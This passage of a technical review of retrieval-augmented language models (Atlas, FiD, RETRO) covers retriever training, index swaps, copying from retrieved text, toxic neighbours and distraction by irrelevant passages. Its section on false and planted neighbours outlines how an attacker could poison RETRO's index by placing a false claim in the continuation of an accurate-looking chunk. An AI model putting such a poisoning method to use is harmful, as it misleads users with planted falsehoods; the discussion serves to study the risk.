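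Izacard and colleagues tried four ways of doing this and adopted one they call Perplexity Distillation. For a question $q$ with the correct answer $a$, the retriever first returns $K$ passages $d_1,\dots,d_K$ with scores $s(d_k,q)$. These scores become shares that sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{retr}}(d_k \mid q) = \frac{e^{s(d_k,q)/\theta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(d_i,q)/\theta}}$$

The number $\theta$ is a temperature, which controls how strongly the shares favour the top scores. The reader then processes each passage separately, and its probability for the correct answer gives a second set of shares:

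$$p_k = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid d_k, q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid d_i, q)}$$

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p_{\text{retr}}(d_k \mid q)}$$

It is 0 when the two sets are equal. Training reduces it by adjusting the retriever, while the reader learns from the usual loss for predicting the answer.

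In the earlier example about *The Lord of the Rings*, the passage on Sala Baker (A) had a score of 6, the one on filming locations (B) 4 and the one on Darth Vader (C) 2. With $\theta = 1$, the retriever's shares are 0.867 for A, 0.117 for B and 0.016 for C. Suppose the reader gives the answer "Sala Baker" a probability of 0.60 with A, 0.03 with B and 0.01 with C. Dividing these by their total of 0.64 gives the reader's shares, which are 0.938, 0.047 and 0.016. The gradient on each score is the retriever's share minus the reader's share, which is −0.071 for A, +0.070 for B and almost 0 for C. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's.

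A passage counts as helpful here if it makes the training answer more likely, whether or not that answer is true. If the training answers are out of date, the retriever learns to give higher scores to passages that support them. The method also barely distinguishes between passages when the reader can answer without them. If the reader gives "Sala Baker" a probability of 0.60 with every passage, the target shares are all one third, and the loss pushes the scores of A, B and C towards the same value. Izacard and colleagues note that the reader's probabilities may not vary much between passages, especially for long outputs, and suggest adjusting the temperature.

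The other three methods score a passage by how much attention the decoder gives it, by how much it contributes to the combined probability of the answer over all passages, or by how much worse the prediction gets without it.

Most of the joint training uses plain text instead of questions. It hides about 15% of the tokens in a stretch of text from Wikipedia or the web, retrieves 20 passages using the rest, and has the reader fill in the gaps. Retrieval excludes the source passage because it contains the hidden words. The model is then trained on a small set of questions to adapt it to question answering. Izacard and colleagues compared several versions with 3 billion parameters, giving each 64 or 1,024 examples from Natural Questions.

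| Version | Exact match, 64 examples | Exact match, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Retrieval, no joint pretraining | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Pretraining with a fixed retriever | 39.9% | 45.3% |
| Perplexity Distillation | 45.0% | 44.9% |
| Attention | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| Combined probability | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| Leaving one passage out | 41.8% | 47.1% |

In the Atlas experiments, adding a retriever barely helped a reader that had not been pretrained with retrieved passages. Pretraining the reader with a fixed retriever brought most of the improvement. Training the retriever as well added five points with 64 training examples and nothing with 1,024. Izacard and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly affects the reader, which learns to use and combine retrieved text. They chose Perplexity Distillation to train the retriever because it was more stable or needed less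 compute than the alternatives, which performed about as well.

The full Atlas model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions after training on 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. With the full training set, Atlas reached 60.4%.

### What Atlas retrieved for exam questions

Izacard and colleagues also examined the passages Atlas retrieved for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For 30% of the questions, the text of the correct option appeared in the top 25 passages. Atlas got 55% of questions right when the correct option appeared in none of the retrieved passages and 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. This is consistent with Atlas using the passages but doesn't prove it, since answers that appear in many passages may also be easier for the model to know without retrieval.

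The researchers then read the passages for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. In 26% of cases, a passage plainly stated everything needed to answer the question, and in 44% the passages gave at least some useful background. In 2%, a passage contained the exam question and its answer. In the remaining 28%, the researchers found nothing that would obviously have made the question easier. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that retrieval worked, especially on a test where guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

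Because the passages are stored outside the model, the researchers could also remove those that might have leaked exam questions and run the test again. Accuracy fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%.

### Replacing the index

Changing the passages tests more directly whether the answers come from them. Izacard and colleagues took fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Atlas on 248 of these questions with the answers from one of the years. Then they tested it on 806 others, once with each year's version of Wikipedia, without retraining in between.

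| Answers used in fine-tuning | Index at test time | Accuracy on 2017 answers | Accuracy on 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

The model's answers changed to match the index, whether the index was newer or older than the answers used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the other year's answers lowered accuracy by only seven or eight points compared with fine-tuning on answers from the same year as the index. A closed-book T5 of the same size, fine-tuned on the 2017 answers, got 12.1% of them right and had no index to update.

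Atlas picks up new facts without retraining, as the original RAG model did in the test with world leaders. It would pick up false facts from a falsified index in the same way.

The swap changed the whole of Wikipedia at once, so the articles on Walcott, Everton and Arsenal would mostly have agreed about where he was playing. It therefore doesn't test how Atlas handles a few false passages. If an attacker alters one article and leaves the rest alone, the decoder receives conflicting passages, which later experiments with false Wikipedia articles tested. The low closed-book score also suggests that, for most of these questions, the weights held little knowledge that could conflict with the passages.

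Changing the index had a smaller effect on Natural Questions. Google users typed those questions around 2018, and Atlas scored 64.0% on them with Wikipedia from December 2018 but 59.6% with Wikipedia from December 2021. Atlas may have lost some of those points by giving newer answers that the answer key doesn't accept. For "when did ireland last beat england at twickenham", the accepted answer is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022.

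An older system adapted far less well. In *SituatedQA* (2021), Zhang and Choi switched DPR and its reader from the December 2018 Wikipedia to the February 2021 version. On questions whose answers had changed since 2018, exact match rose only from 7.2% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning on newer data raised it to 17.2%. The gap could be due to Atlas's much larger reader, to its fine-tuning on questions in the same format as its test questions, or to the broader range of questions Zhang and Choi used.

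### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, tested Atlas's reader only on questions that it answered correctly both with and without a passage. They replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind, such as Rome instead of Tehran as the capital of Iran. In most cases the model's answer shifted towards the false one. The weak parametric knowledge in the index swap therefore can't be the whole reason Atlas follows its passages.

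The reader copied from only some passages. When asked for the capital of Sweden and given a passage saying that Milan had become Sweden's capital in 1634, it output "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When the passage said Italy instead of Sweden, it output "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.64. But when the passage said that Milan had become well known in Sweden, without mentioning a capital, it output "Milan" with a probability of 0.98. In this example, the word "Sweden" was enough to make an irrelevant passage as harmful as a false one.

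Farahani and Johansson studied how the model chooses its answer by disturbing the vectors of particular words and then restoring them a few layers at a time. The words for the subject ("Sweden") and the relation ("capital") had the most effect in the early layers, but the effect shifted to the false answer in later layers. They conclude that the model first assesses whether a passage is relevant and then copies the answer from it. This assessment gives no protection against a false passage about the right subject and relation. The main experiments used a single short passage written from a template, so nothing else in the input contradicted the false answer. Farahani and Johansson caution that language models without special training for retrieval may behave differently.

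### Old and new passages in one index

Many real collections keep old documents when new ones arrive. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, built an index of 50,000 short passages about Grand Slam tennis matches from 1978 to 2019, each stating the players, date and score. They asked Atlas questions such as who had won the Australian Open women's singles final, and attached a date to each one. The correct answer came from the most recent final before that date.

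All the test questions were about 2019 matches, and Gade and Jetcheva asked each one twice, once with a date in 2019 and once with a date in 2020. The answers were the same both times. With 64 training examples, a 770-million-parameter Atlas scored 74.7% when the question had the same year as the right passage, 2019, and 40.9% when it was dated 2020. The retriever ranked the right passage in the top five for 63% of questions with either date, but ranked it first for 54% of those dated 2019 and only 24% of those dated 2020. So for many of the questions that Atlas got wrong, the retriever had ranked the right passage highly along with others about different years. All of these passages were true, but most were out of date for the question.

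Gade and Jetcheva then added a second score to the retriever's similarity score. The second score is higher for passages dated closer to the question, and passages dated after the question are excluded. This raised accuracy on the questions dated 2020 to 68.4% without changing the index or pretraining the model again. The method depends on the passages having correct dates.

FiD has a related problem with news when its reader is out of date. In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) gave it an index of articles going back to 2007 and added articles from 2020 as they appeared. FiD adapted quickly, but it did worse with a reader whose training had stopped in 2019 than with an updated one. Adding new articles helped most with less common names. Updating the reader's weights was particularly useful for common names, where many old and new articles compete. Replacing or extending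 the index therefore only partly substitutes for retraining.

### Combining several statements

Atlas and FiD can, in principle, combine facts from several passages. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022, revised 2023) tested this with EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each question comes with up to 25 short statements. Up to 12 are needed for the answer, and the rest are distractors that mostly mention the same things as the question. The retriever chose from these statements instead of searching a large corpus. To keep the comparison fair, the main experiments used readers of about 250 million parameters, far smaller than the Atlas model in the index swap.

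The retrievers did poorly even when the number of statements to return was specified. Contriever's selections were 47% accurate and DPR's about 15%. A needed statement often shares few words with the question. For a question about what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth, Contriever retrieved the statement that moons orbit planets but missed the one saying that gravity causes orbits, and Atlas then answered "elliptical".

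BehnamGhader and colleagues next bypassed the retriever and gave the readers every needed statement, with or without the distractors. The distractors lowered the performance of Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, by 8.7%. Atlas looked relatively robust, but it had scored lower than Flan-T5 even without distractors, and BehnamGhader and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. If a reader makes poor use of the needed statements, its score has less room to fall when distractors are added.

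Each system did worse with its own retriever. On F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the accepted one, DPR with FiD scored 27.3%, Contriever with Atlas 33.1% and Contriever with Flan-T5 39.7%. But Atlas and FiD outperformed Flan-T5 when the researchers gave each reader a single statement that contained the answer. In a sample of 50 of Flan-T5's replies to such statements, 18% were not based on the statement, and another 32% were correct but scored lower on F1 because they used different words from the accepted answer.

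When Contriever was the retriever and Flan-T5 the reader, Contriever missed at least one needed statement for 290 of 340 questions. Flan-T5 answered 19% of those correctly, and only 34% of the other 50, for which it had every needed statement. BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the retriever, but the questions with complete retrieval may have been easier, for instance because they needed fewer statements. Larger readers did better. An 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 reached an F1 of 51.8% when it had to combine statements, compared with 59.7% when a single statement gave the answer.

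## RETRO: predicting text from retrieved neighbours

RETRO, a language model from 2021, looks up new text after every 64 tokens it reads or writes, whereas FiD and Atlas look up passages once for each question. It can continue any text without being given a question, and it searches a corpus of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues reported that it roughly matched GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with 25 times fewer parameters. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites RETRO and Atlas as signs that retrieval can move knowledge out of a model's weights. Wang, Ping and colleagues noted in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) that the original code and trained model are not public. Later findings therefore come from copies that other researchers built, many of them much smaller than the original.

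### One chunk's path through the model

RETRO divides both its input and its retrieval corpus into chunks of 64 tokens, so a training sequence of 2,048 tokens has 32 chunks. For each chunk $N$ in the corpus, the index stores the average of the vectors that BERT computes for the chunk's tokens. It also stores the text of $N$ and its continuation $F$, the next 64 tokens of the same document. A neighbour is the pair $[N, F]$, 128 tokens in all.

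BERT stays frozen during training, so the researchers could compute the vectors once and look up the neighbours of all the training text in advance. But RETRO's retriever, unlike that of Atlas, is never trained to pick the neighbours that help the model.

Borgeaud and colleagues gave the largest version, with 7.5 billion parameters, the prompt "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". The model continued it as follows:

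1. The prompt served as the first chunk, $C_1$. It had no neighbours, since there was no earlier chunk to search with.
2. BERT turned $C_1$ into a vector, and the search returned the two corpus chunks at the smallest distance $\lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C_1)-\mathrm{BERT}(N)\rVert^2$, along with their continuations. Both neighbours described beavers and their ponds.
3. A small encoder processed each neighbour separately, as FiD's encoder does with passages. It also attended to $C_1$, so the same neighbour would get different vectors if it were retrieved for another text.
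4. The model wrote the second chunk, $C_2$, token by token. In every third layer or so, a step called chunked cross-attention added a weighted sum of the vectors from both neighbours.
5. When $C_2$ was complete, the system searched again with $C_2$ as the query and used the new neighbours for $C_3$.

The text stayed on beavers with retrieval on, but moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos with it off. Even with good neighbours, the text could be inaccurate. In one neighbour of $C_2$, beavers pick up rocks and gnaw at trees, but the model then wrote that they gnaw at rocks.

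Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token:

$$\log p_\theta(\text{text}) = \sum_{t=1}^{2048} \log p_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\ R_1,\dots,R_{c-1}\big), \qquad c = \lceil t/64 \rceil$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token, $c$ is the number of the chunk that contains it, and $R_1$ stands for the neighbours of $C_1$, $R_2$ for those of $C_2$ and so on. The probability of token 129, the first token of the third chunk, depends on tokens 1 to 128 and on the neighbours of $C_1$ and $C_2$. It can't depend on the neighbours of $C_3$, because finding those would require the text the model has yet to predict.

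Cross-attention gives token 129 direct access only to the neighbours of $C_2$. The neighbours of $C_1$ still influence it indirectly, since they affected the model's internal vectors for $C_2$, and later tokens attend to those vectors. A bad neighbour can therefore affect text well beyond the chunk it was retrieved for.

During training, Borgeaud and colleagues removed any neighbour from the same document as the training text, because the neighbour's continuation might be the text the model had to predict. In a 247-million-parameter version, giving the model only the matching chunks $N$ produced 22% of the full improvement from retrieval, and giving it only their continuations $F$ produced 56%.

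### Missing and unhelpful neighbours

Borgeaud and colleagues tested the 7.5-billion-parameter model with retrieval on and off, and compared it with an ordinary language model of similar size. Several of the scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower scores are better on both measures.

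| Test | Ordinary model | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages), bits per byte | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021, bits per byte | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Curation Corpus (article summaries), bits per byte | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles), perplexity | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), accuracy | 69% | 70% | 73% |

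With retrieval off, RETRO performed about as well as the ordinary model, so training with neighbours had not made it dependent on them. Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to already trained language models by training only the new encoder and cross-attention layers. Such a model behaves exactly like the original when retrieval is off. When Borgeaud and colleagues trained the original weights too, performance without retrieval got worse.

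A working system is more likely to retrieve something unhelpful than nothing at all. An experiment with smaller corpora comes close to testing the effect of unhelpful passages, because the nearest neighbours in a small corpus are usually less similar to the text. With 4 billion tokens to search, about the size of Wikipedia, the largest model scored 0.78 on C4, the same as with retrieval off, so the weak neighbours had no measurable effect on average. The model scored 0.74 with 360 billion tokens and 0.71 with 900 billion. It also gained almost nothing from retrieval on the Pile's mathematics problems and technical chat logs, where Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the neighbours were unhelpful.

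RETRO trained with two neighbours per chunk but can use more at test time. On C4, the largest model improved from 0.67 with one neighbour to 0.65 with 30 or 40, then returned to 0.67 with 100. The smallest model stopped improving at about 10. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that neighbours further down the list may be worse. Using 100 neighbours was still much better than using none.

Language models without such training can become much less accurate when given the same kind of text. Wang and colleagues put the top neighbour at the start of the prompt for GPT models that had never trained with retrieval, and accuracy fell to around 24.5%. Without the neighbour, the models had averaged 46.7% to 60.0% on nine tasks, depending on size. RETRO models of the same sizes, given their neighbours, averaged about half a point higher than GPT without the neighbour. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT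 gave too much weight to noisy text. Because RETRO received its neighbours through the encoder and GPT received them in the prompt, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of how the neighbours were supplied.

RETRO's attention weights always sum to 1, even if all the neighbours are useless. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023) reuses RETRO's cross-attention but multiplies what it retrieves by a gating score, which gives the model a more direct way to reduce a neighbour's influence.

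### Noise in the search

In *RETRO-LI*, Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of RETRO built on GPT-2. They wanted to run the similarity search on analog hardware, which is fast but imprecise, and simulated its errors by adding random noise to the neighbours' vectors. Even when the noise's standard deviation was as large as the average size of the vectors' entries, perplexity rose by less than 1%.

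The noise blurred the neighbours that the search had already found but did not replace them with others, so this result does not show that the model tolerates wrong passages. Usable neighbours also helped the model only slightly, lowering its perplexity on WikiText from 19.74 to 19.60. The strongest noise raised it to 19.66, which cancelled more than 40% of that gain.

Poor neighbours may do more damage during training. Rashiti and colleagues trained most of the model from scratch and measured a perplexity of 32.06 without retrieval. With two neighbours per chunk, perplexity fell to 24.05 when a retriever designed for sentence similarity chose them and rose to 50.59 when BERT did. These figures are weak evidence because results varied greatly between runs, and some runs got stuck before training had finished. The better retriever also did worse than no retrieval when it supplied five or seven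 neighbours.

### Passages in the encoder or in the prompt

Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned the largest RETRO for question answering on Natural Questions, replacing its neighbours with DPR's top 20 passages. It scored 45.5% exact match, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary model without passages. FiD had scored 51.4% with about a tenth as many parameters. Unlike FiD, RETRO did not benefit from more than 20 passages. They suspected that RETRO relied less on its encoder's output than FiD did, and suggested looking for ways to force it to rely on that output more.

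Wang and colleagues' own RETRO scored 40.9% when all the passages went through the encoder. It scored 54.1% when they put the top passage in front of the question, as ordinary input to the decoder, and left the rest to the encoder. In the first setup, the model had also received the top passage but evidently made poor use of it.

*InstructRetro* (2023) describes a 48-billion-parameter model trained with RETRO's encoder, which was then switched off for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. For question answering, the retrieved passages were put in the prompt. Removing the encoder left a 43-billion-parameter model with very similar results. Current language models also usually receive passages in the prompt, so findings about RETRO's encoder may not apply to them.

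### The dispute over copying

Retrieval could help RETRO by letting it copy words from its neighbours or combine their content with knowledge in its weights. Borgeaud and colleagues found clear cases of copying. Given the opening of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued the scene almost word for word from copies of the play in its corpus, while the version without retrieval invented dialogue. Copying also explains much of RETRO's very low perplexity on Wikitext103. The researchers had removed the test articles from their Wikipedia data, but overlapping text remained elsewhere in the corpus.

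Other cases are less clear. One of the Wikipedia articles from September 2021 describes the novel *Great Circle*. When RETRO reached the part about the book's reception, its neighbours mentioned reviews in *Publishers Weekly* but came from articles about other books. They made RETRO much better at predicting the magazine's name in the next chunk. A question-answering system would count them as irrelevant because they contained nothing about *Great Circle*.

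To measure how much of the benefit came from copying, Borgeaud and colleagues found the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with similar text in the training data. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks with little overlap. RETRO gained most where the overlap was long, but it still beat the ordinary model on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row. They concluded that RETRO both copies from its neighbours and generalizes from them.

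A chunk that shares no run of eight tokens can still share many runs of two or three. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, therefore examined individual tokens. They labelled each token with a number $n$, the length of the longest run that ends at that token and also appears in a neighbour. Suppose that a neighbour contains "published by Harper in 2019" and the real text is "published by Knopf in 2019". If each word is one token, the labels are:

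| Token in the real text | published | by | Knopf | in | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In Norlund and colleagues' reimplementation, retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens with $n$ above 0. For tokens with $n = 0$, retrieval helped on some and hurt on others, and slightly increased the loss on balance. At $n = 5$, the average loss was 6% of the loss at $n = 0$. Norlund and colleagues say the model enters a "copy mode" when the preceding words match a neighbour.

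The 6% figure overstates the effect of copying, because the fifth word of a stock phrase is easy to predict even without a neighbour. Comparing the model with retrieval on and off gives better evidence, because both measurements use the same tokens.

The model was also much smaller than the largest RETRO. It had 425 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary embeddings, and its dataset of 52 billion tokens was about 2.5% the size of the original. It trained on only 6% of the documents in its training set. Norlund and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for larger models because Borgeaud and colleagues found that the benefit of retrieval stayed about the same as models grew. But Norlund and colleagues did not test a larger model, where the benefit could come from different tokens even if its overall size were the same.

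The two sets of results are compatible. *Publishers Weekly* is a two-word match in a chunk that otherwise overlaps little with its neighbour, so Borgeaud and colleagues would count it towards generalization, while Norlund and colleagues would count it as overlap. The model must do more than repeat a neighbour to pick out that name from an article about another book without also taking that book's author. Still, the token-level results indicate that nearly all of the benefit is on words that the neighbour contains.

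The labels are less informative about false passages. A token gets a high $n$ only if it matches the neighbour, so copying would give the right word. If a neighbour reads "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" and the real text names Sam Altman, the word "Sam" has $n = 0$, despite the five matching words before it. Any harm from copying the wrong name is then grouped with the results for ordinary words that have no match in a neighbour. We therefore can't tell from the small net harm in that group how often a long match leads RETRO to predict a wrong word.

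### Which neighbours help most

Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared two possible explanations for how much a neighbour helps. The improvement on a chunk had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens the chunk shared with its neighbours, and 0.33 with how close their vectors were. The researchers then changed the retriever at test time without retraining the model.

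| Retrieval method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Dense retriever | 10.87 |
| Dense retriever's top 1,000, reordered by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

Reordering helped only a little because the dense retriever's top 1,000 contained just 22% of BM25's top four. BM25's advantage here is in predicting text, and it might not do as well at answering questions. Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested only existing text, so the model always received the correct preceding words. When RETRO generates its own text, each word it copies extends the match with the neighbour, which may make further copying more likely, as seems to have happened with *Hamlet*.

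Training also affects how much RETRO uses its neighbours. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added retrieval to a GPT model with 345 million parameters. They trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a chunk could share with a neighbour. At test time, every version received neighbours without this limit.

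Versions trained with fewer than 32 shared tokens never got below a perplexity of about 10. Versions with higher limits reached about 5.6, some after more training. The first group had apparently learned to ignore retrieval and continued to do so when the neighbours became useful. A shortage of neighbours may be part of the explanation, because the researchers filled the gaps with zeros when too few met the limit.

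Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann also tried replacing one of the four retrieved chunks (two neighbours and their continuations) with a paraphrase of the text used as the search query. Training then took about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000, but the best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1. On Natural Questions, the version with the lowest limit they tested scored about 5% and the version with no limit about 11%. Because both scores are low, they are better evidence of the difference between the versions than of how well a good system would do.

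RETRO learns to ignore its neighbours if they rarely match the text in training, and to copy from them if they often do. Akimoto and colleagues found something similar with FiD, whose attention adapted to the quality of its training passages. In models that take passages in the prompt, copying may be easier to start than to stop. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered such models' internal vectors to switch them between copying from the context and recalling stored knowledge. They could trigger copying by intervening at various places in the input, but restoring recall was more fragile.

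### Toxic neighbours

Wang and colleagues tested whether toxic text in the corpus makes RETRO's output more toxic. They prompted 1.5-billion-parameter GPT and RETRO models with the beginnings of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test, and measured how often the models produced toxic language.

| Model and corpus | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no retrieval | 37% | 74% | 27% |
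| RETRO, pretraining corpus | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 35% | 73% | 25% |

Neighbours from the pretraining corpus had an average toxicity score of 0.177, higher than the 0.146 for the text RETRO wrote with them. Neighbours from Wikipedia averaged 0.132. Wang and colleagues argue that toxic prompts retrieve toxic neighbours, which make the output more toxic. But with the pretraining corpus, the rate of toxic output rose about as much for non-toxic prompts as for toxic ones.

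Keeping only the two least toxic of the 10 nearest neighbours lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 40% to 39%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the more distant neighbours resembled the prompt too little to attract much attention. The results are consistent with toxic neighbours making the output more toxic, but all these differences are small, and Wikipedia differs from the pretraining corpus in subject and style as well as toxicity. A cleaner test would change only the toxicity of the neighbours.

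### False and planted neighbours

No published study appears to have tested RETRO with false or planted neighbours. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate, biased or outdated text in the corpus could compromise its performance, but they did not measure this. They found that retrieval from the pretraining corpus, which was ordinary text with no false statements added, made RETRO slightly more truthful than GPT. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, RETRO chose the true answer 24.8% of the time, compared with 23.4% for GPT.

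The copying results suggest that RETRO would be vulnerable. A false passage about the right subject often matches true text up to the wrong name, and a run of matching words seems to start copying. The design of the index could increase the risk, because the search compares vectors of $N$ alone and the continuation $F$ has no effect on whether a neighbour is retrieved. An attacker could write an accurate opening that resembles the expected text and put the false claim in the next 64 tokens, the part that helps RETRO's predictions most. The attacker would have to guess what text RETRO will process or generate and where the index will divide the planted document.

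RETRO may also resist false neighbours to some extent. It made less use of correct passages than FiD did on Natural Questions, and it might make less use of false ones too. A second neighbour with the correct name could also outweigh the false one. The size of the risk is unknown without an experiment that changes a fact in the neighbours and leaves the rest alone.

Removing a known false passage from the index takes much less computation than retraining the model, and Borgeaud and colleagues propose the same remedy for toxic or biased text. Removal should work for a passage that an attacker added after training. It may not be enough for a falsehood in the original corpus, because RETRO also trained on text from that corpus and may have stored the claim in its weights.

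## Irrelevant passages: the harm they do and training against it

FiD, Atlas and RETRO learned during training how much to rely on retrieved text. Many language models that are given passages in the prompt had no such training, at least in the early studies, and an irrelevant passage can make them less accurate than they are with no passages.

The size of the harm depends partly on how researchers test for it. Suppose that the question is who runs OpenAI, that one passage names Sam Altman, and that another reports Satya Nadella's investment in the company. There are three common experiments:

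- **Adding.** The researcher keeps the Altman passage and puts the Nadella passage next to it. If accuracy falls, the extra passage is to blame.
- **Replacing.** The researcher retrieves several passages and swaps some of them for irrelevant ones. The Altman passage may be among those that disappear.
- **Supplying only irrelevant passages.** The model gets the Nadella passage and nothing else. The fair comparison is with its closed-book answer.

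Replacing retrieved passages with irrelevant ones removes evidence as well as adding distraction, so it exaggerates how easily a model gets distracted. For example, Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, swapped each retrieved passage for a random one with a probability of up to 30%. If only one passage contains the answer, the 30% setting removes it from 30% of the prompts, so even a model that ignored irrelevant text perfectly would lose accuracy.

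### One irrelevant passage

In an early study of the problem, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B one passage per search: the top Google result from Wikipedia, a low-ranked result (ninth on average), or a random passage, which was the top result for some other question. Of the five question sets, only Natural Questions needs just one search per question. The other four need several steps, so the model wrote intermediate questions and searched for each one. In 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle, the question states the steps, as in "Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?" In StrategyQA and Fermi, the model has to work them out, as in "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"

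| Question set | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 13.8 |

Even the top Google result lowered the scores on StrategyQA and Fermi. Random passages lowered the scores on all five datasets, by 8 to 21 points compared with no passage. On Natural Questions, the model scored 18.6 points lower with a random passage than with the top result, but only 7.6 of those points are harm from the random passage. The other 11.0 come from losing the benefit of the top result.

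The worked examples in the prompt strongly affected that harm. The table comes from a prompt whose examples included both top and low-ranked results. When the examples contained no passages, the model scored 28.2 on Natural Questions with a random passage, almost as high as its closed-book score. When every example included a top result, it scored 17.2. Yoran and colleagues suggest that such examples make the model over-use irrelevant text. Even when the model was given the top result, it scored lower after those examples (39.0) than after examples without passages (41.0).

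Some of the errors came from copying. The model correctly named the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital* without retrieval, but went wrong when it received a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for a different role. Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of cases in which retrieval had apparently spoiled a correct answer. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked results but only 37% with random passages, so random text often led to errors that the model had not copied from it. Random passages could also prevent the model from finishing questions with several steps. On 2WikiMQA, it failed to reach any answer within five steps on 37.0% of questions with random passages, usually because it got stuck in a loop, compared with 0.4% with top results.

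### Can random text help?

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found that random documents could improve answers. They added random Wikipedia documents to the retrieved ones until the prompt was full, and accuracy nearly always rose. The largest gain, with four retrieved documents, was 0.07. This was a relative increase of 35%, which implies a rise from about 0.20 to 0.27. The gain remained when the random text came from Reddit. Adding random documents also improved the results of the Falcon model. Documents that were related to the question but lacked the answer lowered accuracy.

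This does not directly contradict the results of Yoran and colleagues, because one study gave the model only the random passage, while the other kept the retrieved documents in the prompt. It is harder to explain why random text should help at all. Random documents rarely contain information about the question, so any benefit must come mainly from a change in how the model uses the rest of the prompt or writes its answer.

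*The Powerless Noise* (2026), a replication, reproduced the original results and then repeated the tests with newer models, better prompts and different output limits. Accuracy rose substantially in every retrieval setting, and the apparent benefit of random documents shrank. *The Powerless Noise* concludes that the original figures did not accurately measure the models' ability to answer, and that the apparent benefit came from a combination of the prompt, the output limits and the scoring. For example, if a test cuts off each reply after a few words, a model that starts with a long preamble gets no credit for an answer it would have given later, so any text that happens to shorten the preamble will raise the score.

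So there is little reason to pad a prompt with random documents, which also take computation to process. The replication gives no reason to doubt the original study's other finding, that related passages without the answer do harm.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

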